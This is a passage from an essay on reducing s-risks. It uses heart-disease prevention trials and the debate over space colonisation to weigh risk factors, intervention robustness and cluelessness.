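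The research group considered three explanations, which bear on different premises. The programme may not have prevented deaths from heart disease. Or it may have prevented them, but seven years was too short to show it, especially since fewer men died than expected and the men outside the programme also improved their habits. Or the advice on smoking and diet may have helped some men while the blood pressure drugs harmed others. The group thought the last explanation the most likely. If it was right, combining several actions in one programme hid both a benefit and a side effect.

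The improvement among the other men also affects the comparison premise. A programme gets credit only for the difference it makes, and that difference shrinks if people are already changing for other reasons.

Stamler, Neaton and colleagues (2012), in *Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial Revisited*, argued that too few men had died for the trial to detect a modest benefit. They therefore counted heart attacks, heart failure and coronary surgery as well as deaths. By this measure, 520 men in the programme and 602 of the other men had serious coronary disease during the trial, so the risk was about 14% lower for men in the programme.

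This is reasonable evidence that the programme did some good, but the researchers chose the combined measure after the trial was over. The trial was also not blinded, and its designers had earlier left non-fatal heart attacks out of the main result because they feared bias. The programme lowered blood pressure enough that strokes should have become less common, yet 49 men in it had strokes, compared with 41 of the others. With so few strokes, the difference may be due to chance.

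Twenty years after the trial ended, 2,713 men from the programme and 2,735 of the others had died. Nobody had checked whether the men kept up their new habits, so we can't tell whether the benefit disappeared because they went back to their old ones.

Pooled results from many trials are no more encouraging. *Multiple risk factor interventions for primary prevention of coronary heart disease* (Ebrahim, Taylor and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 55 randomised trials of counselling and education, with 163,471 participants. Systolic blood pressure, the higher number in a reading, fell only about 2.7 mm of mercury more in the groups that received the advice than in the others. In the trials that reported deaths, the advice made no difference to the odds of dying from any cause, and the odds of dying from coronary heart disease were 1% lower. The review could still have missed a real reduction of about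 8% in coronary deaths.

The odds of death did fall, by 22%, in trials of people with high blood pressure or diabetes. But many of these people were taking drugs, and Ebrahim and colleagues could not separate the effect of the drugs from that of the advice. Cochrane's public summary, *Multiple risk factor interventions for coronary heart disease*, suggests that the small improvements in blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking may not have lasted. Biases in some of the trials might also have exaggerated them.

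Blood pressure does matter. *Multifaceted Intensive Blood Pressure Control Model in Older and Younger Individuals* describes a randomised trial in which patients with high blood pressure received intensive treatment or their usual care for about four years. The rate of cardiovascular disease was 2.2% a year with intensive treatment and 3.0% with usual care. This trial targeted the same cause as the counselling trials, but used a much stronger means of changing it.

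A factor can therefore be a real cause in many scenarios and still be hard to change with existing methods. If this happens with blood pressure, which a doctor can measure in a minute, it could easily happen with hostility between great powers.

### North Karelia

A famous success in changing risk factors for heart disease comes from North Karelia, a province in eastern Finland where unusually many people died of it. Local representatives petitioned the government for help, and a prevention programme began in 1972 (Vartiainen 2018, *The North Karelia Project*). The programme tried to lower cholesterol, blood pressure and smoking throughout the province by changing how people lived and improving drug treatment. After five years, similar work began across the country.

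By 2014, the death rate from coronary disease among middle-aged people had fallen by 84%. Vartiainen attributes about two thirds of the decline to changes in risk factors and the rest to new treatments.

Ebrahim and colleagues doubt that the project caused the improvement, because risk factors and coronary deaths followed similar trends in comparison regions at the same time. They suggest that the high death rate, which was alarming people in many countries, may have led to the project. In Minnesota, where researchers compared towns with and without an intensive health campaign, the campaign made almost no difference to risk factors or deaths.

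The Finnish figures seem to me good evidence for causation and weak evidence for leverage. They suggest that when cholesterol, blood pressure and smoking fall across a whole population, many fewer people die. They don't show that this kind of programme is what makes them fall. (The spread of the programme to the rest of Finland makes later comparisons harder to interpret, since the other regions were no longer going without it.)

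Ebrahim and colleagues recommend prioritising taxes and laws over advice, including measures to reduce smoking and cut the fat and hidden salt in people's diets. A cigarette tax reaches people who will never see a counsellor, and it keeps working after a campaign has ended.

The same difference exists for s-risks. Urging AI developers to be careful is a kind of counselling, and it leaves the competitive pressure on them unchanged. An agreement that lets developers check on each other changes their situation, so it is more likely to last. Similarly, appeals to care about artificial minds could achieve less than a cheap way to build useful minds that do not suffer.

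### High-risk people and whole populations

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose distinguished two strategies of prevention. A high-risk strategy finds the people most likely to fall ill and treats them, while a population strategy tries to lower everyone's risk a little. Rose pointed out that a large number of people at small risk may produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk.

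In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 100 have a 10% risk of heart disease and 900 have a 2% risk, so we would expect 10 cases in the first group and 18 in the second. Halving the high-risk group's risk would prevent 5 cases, while cutting everyone's risk by a fifth would prevent 5.6. The population strategy prevents more because the high-risk group accounts for only 36% of cases. The threshold is again 40%, the share at which the two strategies would prevent equally many.

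The benefit to each person is tiny. In the larger group, a person's risk falls from 2% to 1.6%, so about 249 of every 250 people who change their habits gain nothing from it. Rose called this the prevention paradox. It helps explain why advice is a poor tool for a population strategy, since few people will give up something they enjoy for such a small chance of benefit.

The Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial used a high-risk strategy, which targets individuals at high risk. Ebrahim and colleagues note that randomised trials are better suited to testing such strategies than to testing population strategies, which try to change a whole society. The shortage of successful trials is therefore weaker evidence against population strategies than it might seem.

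Whether efforts to prevent s-risks should target a few people or the whole population depends on how concentrated the danger is. A malevolent person with no power can't cause an s-risk, so most of the danger from malevolence probably comes from the few people who might control governments, armies or AI laboratories. Checking those people thoroughly seems far more promising than trying to make the whole population slightly less callous. A population strategy is more suitable for indifference, because millions of buyers and voters can jointly sustain an industry that causes suffering, even if none of them is powerful. Ideally, that strategy would work through laws and prices as well as persuasion.

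### What people could do about each factor

Baumann's book and the Center's guide suggest actions against most of the proposed factors.

| Risk factor | Proposed action | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Moral advocacy | People with other values may campaign against it |
| Conflict and hostility | Political institutions that encourage compromise | One person can add little, since many already work on it |
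| Malevolent actors | Screening, and limits on any one person's power | Nobody has a test that a clever liar cannot pass |
| Competitive pressure | Agreements between AI developers | Each must be able to verify that the others comply |
| Dangerous uses of advanced technology | AI systems designed to avoid destructive conflict | Developers must adopt the designs |
| Unawareness | Research, and preparing people to act later | They may have little time when the danger appears |

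Moral advocacy is arguably the broadest intervention. According to the Center's guide, an s-risk can happen only if the agents with most of the power are not motivated enough to prevent it, so if those agents cared more about severe suffering, that could help against every type of s-risk. But promoting one set of values may provoke others to promote theirs, wasting much of the effort on both sides. The Center prefers forms of advocacy that open-minded people with different values would welcome, such as presenting thought experiments that philosophers have neglected.

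Better political institutions could affect several risk factors at once. They could make it easier for factions to compromise and harder for malevolent people to gain power. More cooperation between countries could also slow technological races.

Reducing malevolence is a narrower intervention, which Baumann argues is more targeted at s-risks and more robust than other attempts to improve people's moral character. The guide suggests that AI laboratories could strengthen their defences against hackers and their internal checks and balances to prevent a malevolent person from gaining sole control of a powerful system. Neither measure requires identifying malevolent people first, which avoids the problem of testing for malevolence.

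For emerging technology, the Center favours research on how AI systems with different goals could avoid fighting. Two systems might fail to agree because they have different but reasonable ideas of what is fair. One proposal, called a safe Pareto improvement, changes how the systems handle a dispute so that every side does at least as well as it otherwise would have. For example, the systems' owners might agree in advance to hold any fight in a harmless simulation and accept the result. If the simulation matches the real fight closely enough, each side has the same chance of winning as before, without the destruction.

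The guide also requires that the condition an action changes depend on what people do in the near future, since trying to change something inevitable is wasted effort, and that the change last. The heart trials suggest taking durability seriously. An s-risk might be a century away, so a campaign that reduces hostility for ten years could leave expected severity almost unchanged unless something important happens during those years, such as people writing rules that later generations will find hard to change.

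### Choosing between targeted and broad work

The Center's guide makes a case for both targeted and broad work and does not decide between them. Its main argument for targeted work is that an action limited to a few well-understood variables is less likely to backfire than a broad one, which affects so many parts of society that nobody can follow all the consequences.

Targeted work may also be more tractable. Making an AI system do everything its designers want is a very difficult problem. Preventing the system from threatening or punishing others on a vast scale might require solving only part of that problem.

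The Center favours broad work partly because a targeted plan often depends on a detailed model of how an s-risk would come about. If the model leaves out one crucial consideration, the plan may achieve nothing, and planners who trust such models tend to overestimate how effective their plans are. Someone who finds all the detailed scenarios too speculative therefore has a reason to prefer broad work, if they think they can control its side effects.

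Some broad causes are also crowded. Many people already try to reduce political polarisation because they want better government, and they will probably take the best opportunities whether or not they have heard of s-risks. Suppose each doubling of the number of people working on a problem produces the same amount of progress. If 10,000 people work on polarisation and 50 work on conflict between AI systems, one more person makes about 200 times as much proportional difference to the smaller group. Doubling the work on polarisation would have to do 200 times as much good before it made sense for that person to join the larger group. (The numbers are invented, and progress may not follow this pattern.)

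Crowding matters less if existing work overlooks what is most important for s-risks. Most campaigns against polarisation try to reconcile voters within one country. They may do little about hostility between states racing to build powerful weapons, and nothing about AI systems that bargain on those states' behalf.

This suggests choosing a broad risk factor and then looking for a narrow, neglected action that changes it. Someone worried about hostility might study how AI systems can reach agreements when their owners distrust each other, rather than campaign for national harmony. The Center considers this work neglected even compared with other work on AI safety. It would also be easier to evaluate than a campaign, because researchers could put the systems into disputes and count how often they reach a settlement.

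## When a factor's direction is uncertain

Reducing a risk factor lowers expected severity only if the factor does more harm than good across all the scenarios it affects. Several conditions discussed in the s-risk literature make some scenarios worse and others better, so an intervention could change one of them as planned and still make the future more dangerous.

### Compassion and extortion

Wider compassion should reduce incidental s-risks, and natural ones too if people use technology to help. But it may increase agential s-risks, as Baumann notes in his 2019 post for the Center on Long-Term Risk.

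He does not say how, but extortion is a plausible mechanism. If a powerful group cares about artificial minds, somebody may threaten to torture them to win territory or obedience from that group, and may carry out the threat if the group refuses. The threat would gain nothing if nobody cared about those minds. Compassion for victims can also turn into a wish to make the culprits suffer.

Suppose a campaign for wider compassion cuts the expected severity of incidental and natural s-risks by 20% and raises that of agential s-risks by 10%. If agential s-risks account for a share q of the total, the total changes by

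10% × q − 20% × (1 − q)

If q is more than two thirds, this is positive and the campaign does net harm. In general, an action that reduces severity by a fraction a in most scenarios and increases it by a fraction b in one class of scenarios does net harm if that class accounts for more than a/(a + b) of expected severity.

A class of scenarios can pass two thirds even if it is very unlikely. In this invented example, the campaign changes only the probabilities:

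| Type of s-risk | Probability before | Probability after | Severity | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental and natural | 1% | 0.8% | 100 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Agential | 0.01% | 0.011% | 25,000 | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| Total | 1.01% | 0.811% | | 3.5 | 3.55 |

The campaign makes s-risks about a fifth less likely but slightly raises expected severity. A planner who looked only at the probability of an s-risk would call the campaign a success.

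We don't know whether agential s-risks account for two thirds of expected severity. Somebody who wants victims to suffer will probably make each of them suffer more than an indifferent industry would, but the industry might have far more victims. The 10% side effect is also a guess. If it were only 2%, the campaign would do net harm only if agential s-risks accounted for more than about 91% of the total. If it were 20%, that threshold would fall to half.

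### Strong defence and global policing

Baumann worries that strong defence protects cruel rulers from outsiders as well as peaceful societies from conquest. A simple model shows how hard it is to say which effect is larger.

Suppose a hundred equally strong powers divide the accessible universe evenly, and one of them would torture everyone under its control. If no power can conquer another, the torturer keeps its 1% forever. If attackers have the advantage and one power eventually conquers all the others, the torturer has a 1% chance of controlling everything. The expected suffering under the torturer is the same in both cases.

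Changing the assumptions can make one option better. Weak defence is better if the other 99 powers would join forces against the torturer, because they could win. Strong defence is better if ruthless powers are more successful at conquest, because it confines them. Wars of conquest would also cause suffering. The direction of this factor therefore depends on how alliances form and what kind of ruler wins wars, and we know little about either in the far future.

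Policing raises a similar problem. Nick Bostrom argues that humanity needs effective global governance and preventive policing, because otherwise a few people with a destructive new technology could do enormous damage. Baumann thinks much of this argument carries over to s-risks. A worldwide police force might well stop a sadist from secretly running a million tortured minds. But if a malevolent person gained control of that force, nobody would be left to stop them.

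### The dispute over space colonisation

Space colonisation would multiply the number of beings who could suffer, and some philosophers also expect it to lead to war. Torres (2018) concludes in *Why we should think twice about colonizing space* that colonisation could make humanity's annihilation more likely. In a longer article in the journal *Futures*, Torres connects colonisation with s-risks and, according to the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), calls every second of delay "immensely desirable".

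Ćirković replied in the same journal with *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. According to Ćirković, Torres argues that settlers in different places would evolve into different species with their own politics and religions. No common authority could keep the peace between them, so they would live in constant fear of one another and often fight. Torres takes this picture from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who thought people without a strong ruler would be in a permanent state of war.

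Ćirković doubts that such settlers would be so warlike. He argues that human aggression comes from natural selection, and that minds able to copy themselves at will would have lost most of it. This conclusion seems hasty. Two civilisations with no aggressive instinct might still arm themselves out of fear, because neither can be sure what the other intends.

He is more convincing about distance. Messages between planets of the Solar System take minutes or hours. Messages between nearby stars would take years or decades, comparable to the delays in ancient empires. Settlers would be as isolated as Torres expects only across much larger distances, so Torres's argument is far weaker against a colony on Mars than against settling other galaxies.

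Ćirković also thinks that wars between stars would hardly ever be worth fighting. An attacker would have to send forces across an enormous distance, the defenders could destroy whatever the attacker hoped to steal, and anyone who wanted resources could get them from billions of undefended stars instead. This is a good reply to a prediction of constant war, but it is little reason to worry less about s-risks. If nobody can successfully attack a distant star system, nobody can rescue the beings inside it either, which is the situation Baumann fears.

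The reply argues that if humans stay on Earth, another intelligent species might settle the galaxy instead, and it might not cause less suffering than humans would. Wild animals would also keep suffering on Earth and on any other planets that have them.

We can work out what this argument needs. Let u be the probability that somebody else would settle a region that humans leave alone. Let A be the suffering they would cause there, and H the suffering if humans settle it first and keep everyone else out. Human settlement reduces expected suffering only if

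u × A > H

If u is 10%, the others would have to be more than ten times as bad as humans. Ćirković thinks there are good reasons to expect life and intelligence to be fairly common, which would make u larger. If u were close to 100%, the question would be whether humans are kinder than the average species that settles space, and we have only one species to judge from. The formula also favours colonisation by assuming that humans would keep the others out, but the two might go to war.

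Ćirković's last main objection to a ban is that preventing diversity would also require controlling life on Earth, where people could become just as diverse. He considers this repugnant, and says nobody has shown that such repression would cause less suffering than diversity would. A government strong enough to stop everyone from leaving Earth for centuries would also be dangerous if a tyrant took it over.

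Some of the disagreement is about values, so two people could agree about everything that would happen in space and still disagree about whether to go. Ćirković complains that Torres mentions simulations full of suffering but leaves out the good that other simulations might contain. In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, Gottlieb (2023) sets out a neutral framework in which the answer depends partly on how much happiness and suffering the future will contain and how much weight each deserves. Knutsson thinks happy lives do not make up for the risk so easily, because the victims in a terrible future would be different individuals from those who would have flourished in a good one, and none of them can consent to the gamble.

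If we count only suffering, the case that colonisation raises expected severity seems stronger than the case that it lowers it. More room for minds means more possible victims. The opposite case depends on there being other settlers who are worse than we are, or on humans choosing to help animals on other planets. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2015) also thinks colonisation would probably increase total suffering, even if humans stay in control, partly because they might take wild animals with them (Center on Long-Term Risk copy). But it does not follow that trying to delay colonisation would reduce suffering.

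### Outcome robustness and implementation robustness

A risk factor's direction can be clear even when every available way of changing it is dangerous. People may also know exactly how to change a condition without knowing whether they should. DiGiovanni names these two problems in *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* (November 2025) and credits the distinction to Anni Leskelä.

An intervention has outcome robustness if moving its target in the intended direction would do good overall. It has implementation robustness if it would move the target that way without side effects that outweigh the benefit. In both cases, the argument should not depend on things that are unusually hard to estimate, such as undiscovered ways the intervention could backfire.

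DiGiovanni thinks it is unclear whether it would be better for humans to settle space than for an AI system with goals its designers did not intend, because both descriptions cover a huge variety of futures. This is an example of a failure of outcome robustness. His example of a failure of implementation robustness is AI safety work that makes companies complacent and so increases the danger it was meant to reduce.

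The same distinction applies to the medical cases. The drugs raised HDL cholesterol but did not improve patients' outcomes, while the advice on diet and smoking failed in implementation.

*Sadism and s-risks from first principles* applies both tests to one risk factor, the power of sadistic agents relative to others. The essay defines sadism broadly, as wanting there to be more suffering for its own sake, so someone who wants the guilty to suffer counts as a sadist even if they take no pleasure in it.

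The main concern about implementation in the essay is that publicity could backfire. Almost any work against sadism, including research, draws attention to the ideas behind it. Since hardly anyone would create astronomical suffering out of sadism by default, talking about the possibility might make it more likely. Publicity could also reduce the risk if learning about sadism persuaded people that it is horrible and helped those with sadistic tendencies to overcome them. The essay suggests looking for historical evidence of what happened when traits like sadism became better known, and running surveys or experiments.

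On outcome, the essay points out that actions against sadism usually change other things too. Sadism might go together with traits that make agents worse at surviving or keeping control of the future. If so, a world with less sadism could have more agents competing for power and more conflict between them. Actions against sadism may also have harmful effects that nobody has thought of.

The worry about publicity seems serious for public campaigns but much less so for quiet precautions. An AI laboratory can require two people to approve any change to a powerful system without mentioning sadists. The worry about outcome is more speculative. The extra conflict would reverse the factor's direction only if it caused more suffering than the sadists would have caused, and the essay gives no estimate of either. Limiting the power of sadists still looks like one of the safer bets, but even here the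 factor's direction is a judgement.

### Cluelessness and unawareness

A deeper objection is that unknown effects may matter more than the known ones weighed in all these examples.

This is a form of the problem of cluelessness. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide cites a 2016 paper on the problem by the philosopher Hilary Greaves. The guide also says that small improvements might not add up over time, because an unpredictable event could cancel them or make them harmful.

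Not knowing an action's distant effects matters less when we have no more reason to expect harm than benefit. Holding a door open for someone changes the future in countless ways, but nothing suggests that these changes are bad on the whole. But we have reasons to expect that a campaign for compassion would reduce some kinds of suffering and reasons to expect that it would increase others, with no agreed way to weigh these reasons against each other.

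*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) develops the objection using the idea of unawareness, which takes two forms. People have never imagined some future outcomes, and they can describe the others only in broad terms, such as "humans settle the galaxy".

His argument has three premises. First, to prefer one action to another because of its total consequences, we need a reason to expect that an ideal reasoner who could add up all the consequences would rank it higher. Second, we have no such reason if our understanding of the consequences is too coarse. Third, our understanding is that coarse when the consequences include everything that will ever happen to anyone. He concludes that a concern for everyone's welfare gives us no justification for preferring any action to any other. Other values, such as honesty and compassion for people we meet, can still guide us.

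In the compassion campaign example, suppose we can say only that agential s-risks account for between 40% and 90% of expected severity. The campaign's effect then lies between an 8% reduction and a 7% increase. DiGiovanni would call it arbitrary to take the midpoint, 65%, and conclude that the campaign does a tiny amount of good, because nothing in the evidence favours 65% over 70%, which would give the opposite answer. On his view, one action is better than another only if it does better under every reasonable choice of numbers.

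DiGiovanni argues that not knowing whether undiscovered effects are good or bad is different from knowing that they balance. This is an answer to some critics, who reply that such effects should cancel out because we do not know their direction. Learning about one new effect should also change what we expect of those we have yet to discover. A planner who has just learned that compassion might encourage extortion has some reason to suspect that the campaign has other hidden harms, but cannot say how strong that reason is.

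Others say that our intuitions about what does good only need to be slightly better than chance. DiGiovanni replies that we have no direct evidence that they are better than chance on this scale. The possibilities that occur to us may be the ones we find interesting rather than a fair sample of all possibilities. We can trust rough guesses in everyday life because we understand how ordinary things work or have often succeeded in similar situations, and neither is true of the far future.

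The argument is hard to dismiss, but its first premise and its rejection of best guesses are open to dispute, and DiGiovanni says he is relatively confused about both. He points out that what someone should do depends on where they think the argument fails. People who think they may ignore the effects they cannot judge should arguably work on present-day problems, where there is less uncertainty. People who trust their best guesses about the whole future should take account of as many strange considerations as they can, including those that make their favourite projects look bad.

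### Whether risk factors avoid the problem

Baumann proposed risk factors partly because nobody can list all the scenarios, but for some factors we face the same difficulty when we try to work out their direction.

A factor's overall direction depends on its effects in every scenario, including those nobody has imagined. We can say something about the unimagined ones only if we expect the factor to work the same way there. That is reasonable for a sadist with unlimited power, who would cause suffering in almost any setting, but not for compassion or strong defence, which help in some circumstances and do harm in others. To find their overall direction, we would need to know how much each kind of scenario contributes to expected severity, and the scenarios we have missed could change the answer.

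Even then, risk factors simplify the question. A planner considering the compassion campaign needs to estimate one share and two effects instead of hundreds of probabilities. If the estimates stay as wide as 40–90%, the planner still can't decide, but can see which piece of information would settle the question.

### Chess, lasting states and later generations

Vinding (2022) is more hopeful in *Radical uncertainty about outcomes need not imply (similarly) radical uncertainty about strategies*. Chess players cannot predict how a game will unfold because there are too many possible games, but they know many strategies that help in most of them, such as not losing pieces without good reason. Politicians and engineers likewise make sensible plans without being able to predict how those plans will turn out.

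Vinding accepts that these people have much narrower aims than reducing suffering everywhere. Larger aims also bring more uncertainty about strategy, but he sees no reason for it to grow as fast as uncertainty about outcomes. In many video games, the best strategies would stay much the same however large the game became, because players would still want to gather resources, learn more and strengthen their position. To reduce suffering, he recommends building up the movement of people who work on it and promoting cooperation and concern about suffering. He also warns that too much hesitation has downsides.

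Vinding is right that we cannot infer that no strategy is reliable just because the future is unpredictable. But chess players learned their strategies by winning and losing games. They advise against losing pieces without good reason, and they know when a sacrifice is worth making because they have seen what happened when others tried it. People working on s-risks have no comparable record of outcomes to study. One of Vinding's three strategies, promoting concern for suffering, is also close to the factor whose direction Baumann questions.

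His argument is strongest for resources and knowledge, which are useful for almost any aim. Someone who wants to reduce suffering will probably do it better with more of both, whatever the future is like. But the benefit still depends on who ends up with the resources. A movement can split, change its goals or attract opponents, and somebody may learn how to make threats from a discovery about how to prevent them.

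Another response, from the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, is to influence which lasting state the world settles into. Suppose the world will soon settle into either state X or state Y, and X is more prone to s-risks. Someone trying to make Y more likely only has to predict events up to that point, not the effects of each action over thousands of years.

This reply makes implementation easier, but we still have to know which state is worse. An action that moves one percentage point of probability from X to Y lowers expected severity by

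1% × (severity expected in X − severity expected in Y)

The action helps if we estimate 6–10 units for X and 1–5 for Y, but it might do harm if the estimate for X is 2–10. The estimates can therefore be vague as long as their ranges don't overlap. The ranges for permanent rule by a sadist and permanent rule by a government with working limits on its power probably don't overlap. Those for rule by humans and rule by AI systems may overlap, if DiGiovanni is right. The guide adds that it may be hard to stop the world from drifting into a bad state that nobody chose.

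The guide also suggests helping later generations to prevent s-risks. This should work well if those people care about suffering and still have time to act, but badly if the world enters a lasting state first or if they use what we leave them for something else. To help them, the guide proposes a norm against actions that risk immense suffering. Such a norm seems useful in a wide range of futures, partly because people can agree to be careful without agreeing about much else. It would be less useful if only conscientious people followed it and reckless people gained power as a result.

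Together, these replies make it plausible that a few actions are better than doing nothing, at least for someone who does not require, as DiGiovanni does, that an action be better under every reasonable estimate. None of them shows that we can identify the best action.

### Trading one risk for another

Knutsson emphasises that any new risks a precaution creates count against it. For example, keeping humanity alive makes it possible for future people to suffer and to cause suffering. He therefore thinks measures to prevent extinction should generally be limited to those that also reduce the risk of severe, large-scale suffering, or at least do not increase it.

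The rule is demanding, and someone who values humanity's survival more than Knutsson does will sometimes accept a small increase in s-risks in return for a large reduction in extinction risk. But the rule is useful for choosing between measures that are about equally good at preventing extinction. Avoiding a war between great powers easily satisfies the rule, while building disaster shelters may not.

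Knutsson also warns against assuming that a risk factor is harmful overall. He suggests that some philosophical ideas, such as the belief that humanity has a cosmic purpose to settle the universe, may be risk factors for s-risks, but he says this is no reason to silence them. Suppressing an idea might do more harm than the idea itself.

His favourite measures serve several aims at once. One such measure is to help the victims of wars of aggression in ways that also make them better able to defend themselves. This relieves suffering now and may discourage future aggressors by making attacks less rewarding. Even if it had no effect on s-risks, the help would be worth giving. But it could still do harm if today's victims later used their new strength badly.

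### Splitting factors and pairing actions

A careful planner can often divide a factor with an uncertain direction into parts that are easier to judge.

| Factor | Part to strengthen | Part to limit |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion | Willingness to give something up to avoid causing suffering | Willingness to give in to threats, and the wish for revenge |
| Strong defence | Protection of the beings inside a territory | Protection of rulers from any outside check |
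| Space colonisation | Rules that settlers can enforce | Settlement before such rules exist |
| Spite in AI systems | Readiness to resist bullying | Wanting others to suffer |

Splitting the factors in this way also makes some disagreements easier to resolve. Tomasik recommends working to make an intergalactic future good if it happens, without opposing other people's dreams of space travel. People who strongly disagree about whether colonisation is good can all support rules against cruelty in space, so they don't have to spend effort fighting each other.

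The last row of the table comes from *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, which distinguishes sadism from spite. Some spite may be worth keeping because it deters bullying.

Splitting a factor into parts does not help if nobody can change the parts separately. For example, a campaign to increase people's compassion for victims may also increase their anger at those who hurt them. An alternative is to add a second intervention that offsets the side effects of the first.

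The compassion campaign raised the expected severity of agential s-risks by 10%. Suppose that a second project makes AI systems harder to extort, perhaps with surrogate goals, and reduces agential s-risks by 15%. Assuming the effects multiply, the two together leave agential s-risks at

1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935

of their original level, a reduction of 6.5%. Incidental and natural s-risks still fall by 20%. The pair therefore does good whether agential s-risks hold 5% or 95% of expected severity, and the planner no longer needs to estimate that share.

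The planner still needs a rough estimate of the side effect's size. If the campaign really raised agential s-risks by 30%, the pair would leave them about 10% higher than before. A cautious planner would choose an offsetting project strong enough to cover a pessimistic estimate, and would finish it before the campaign made anyone a worthwhile target for extortion. Pairing cannot offset a side effect nobody has noticed, so it is worth paying critics to look for one first.
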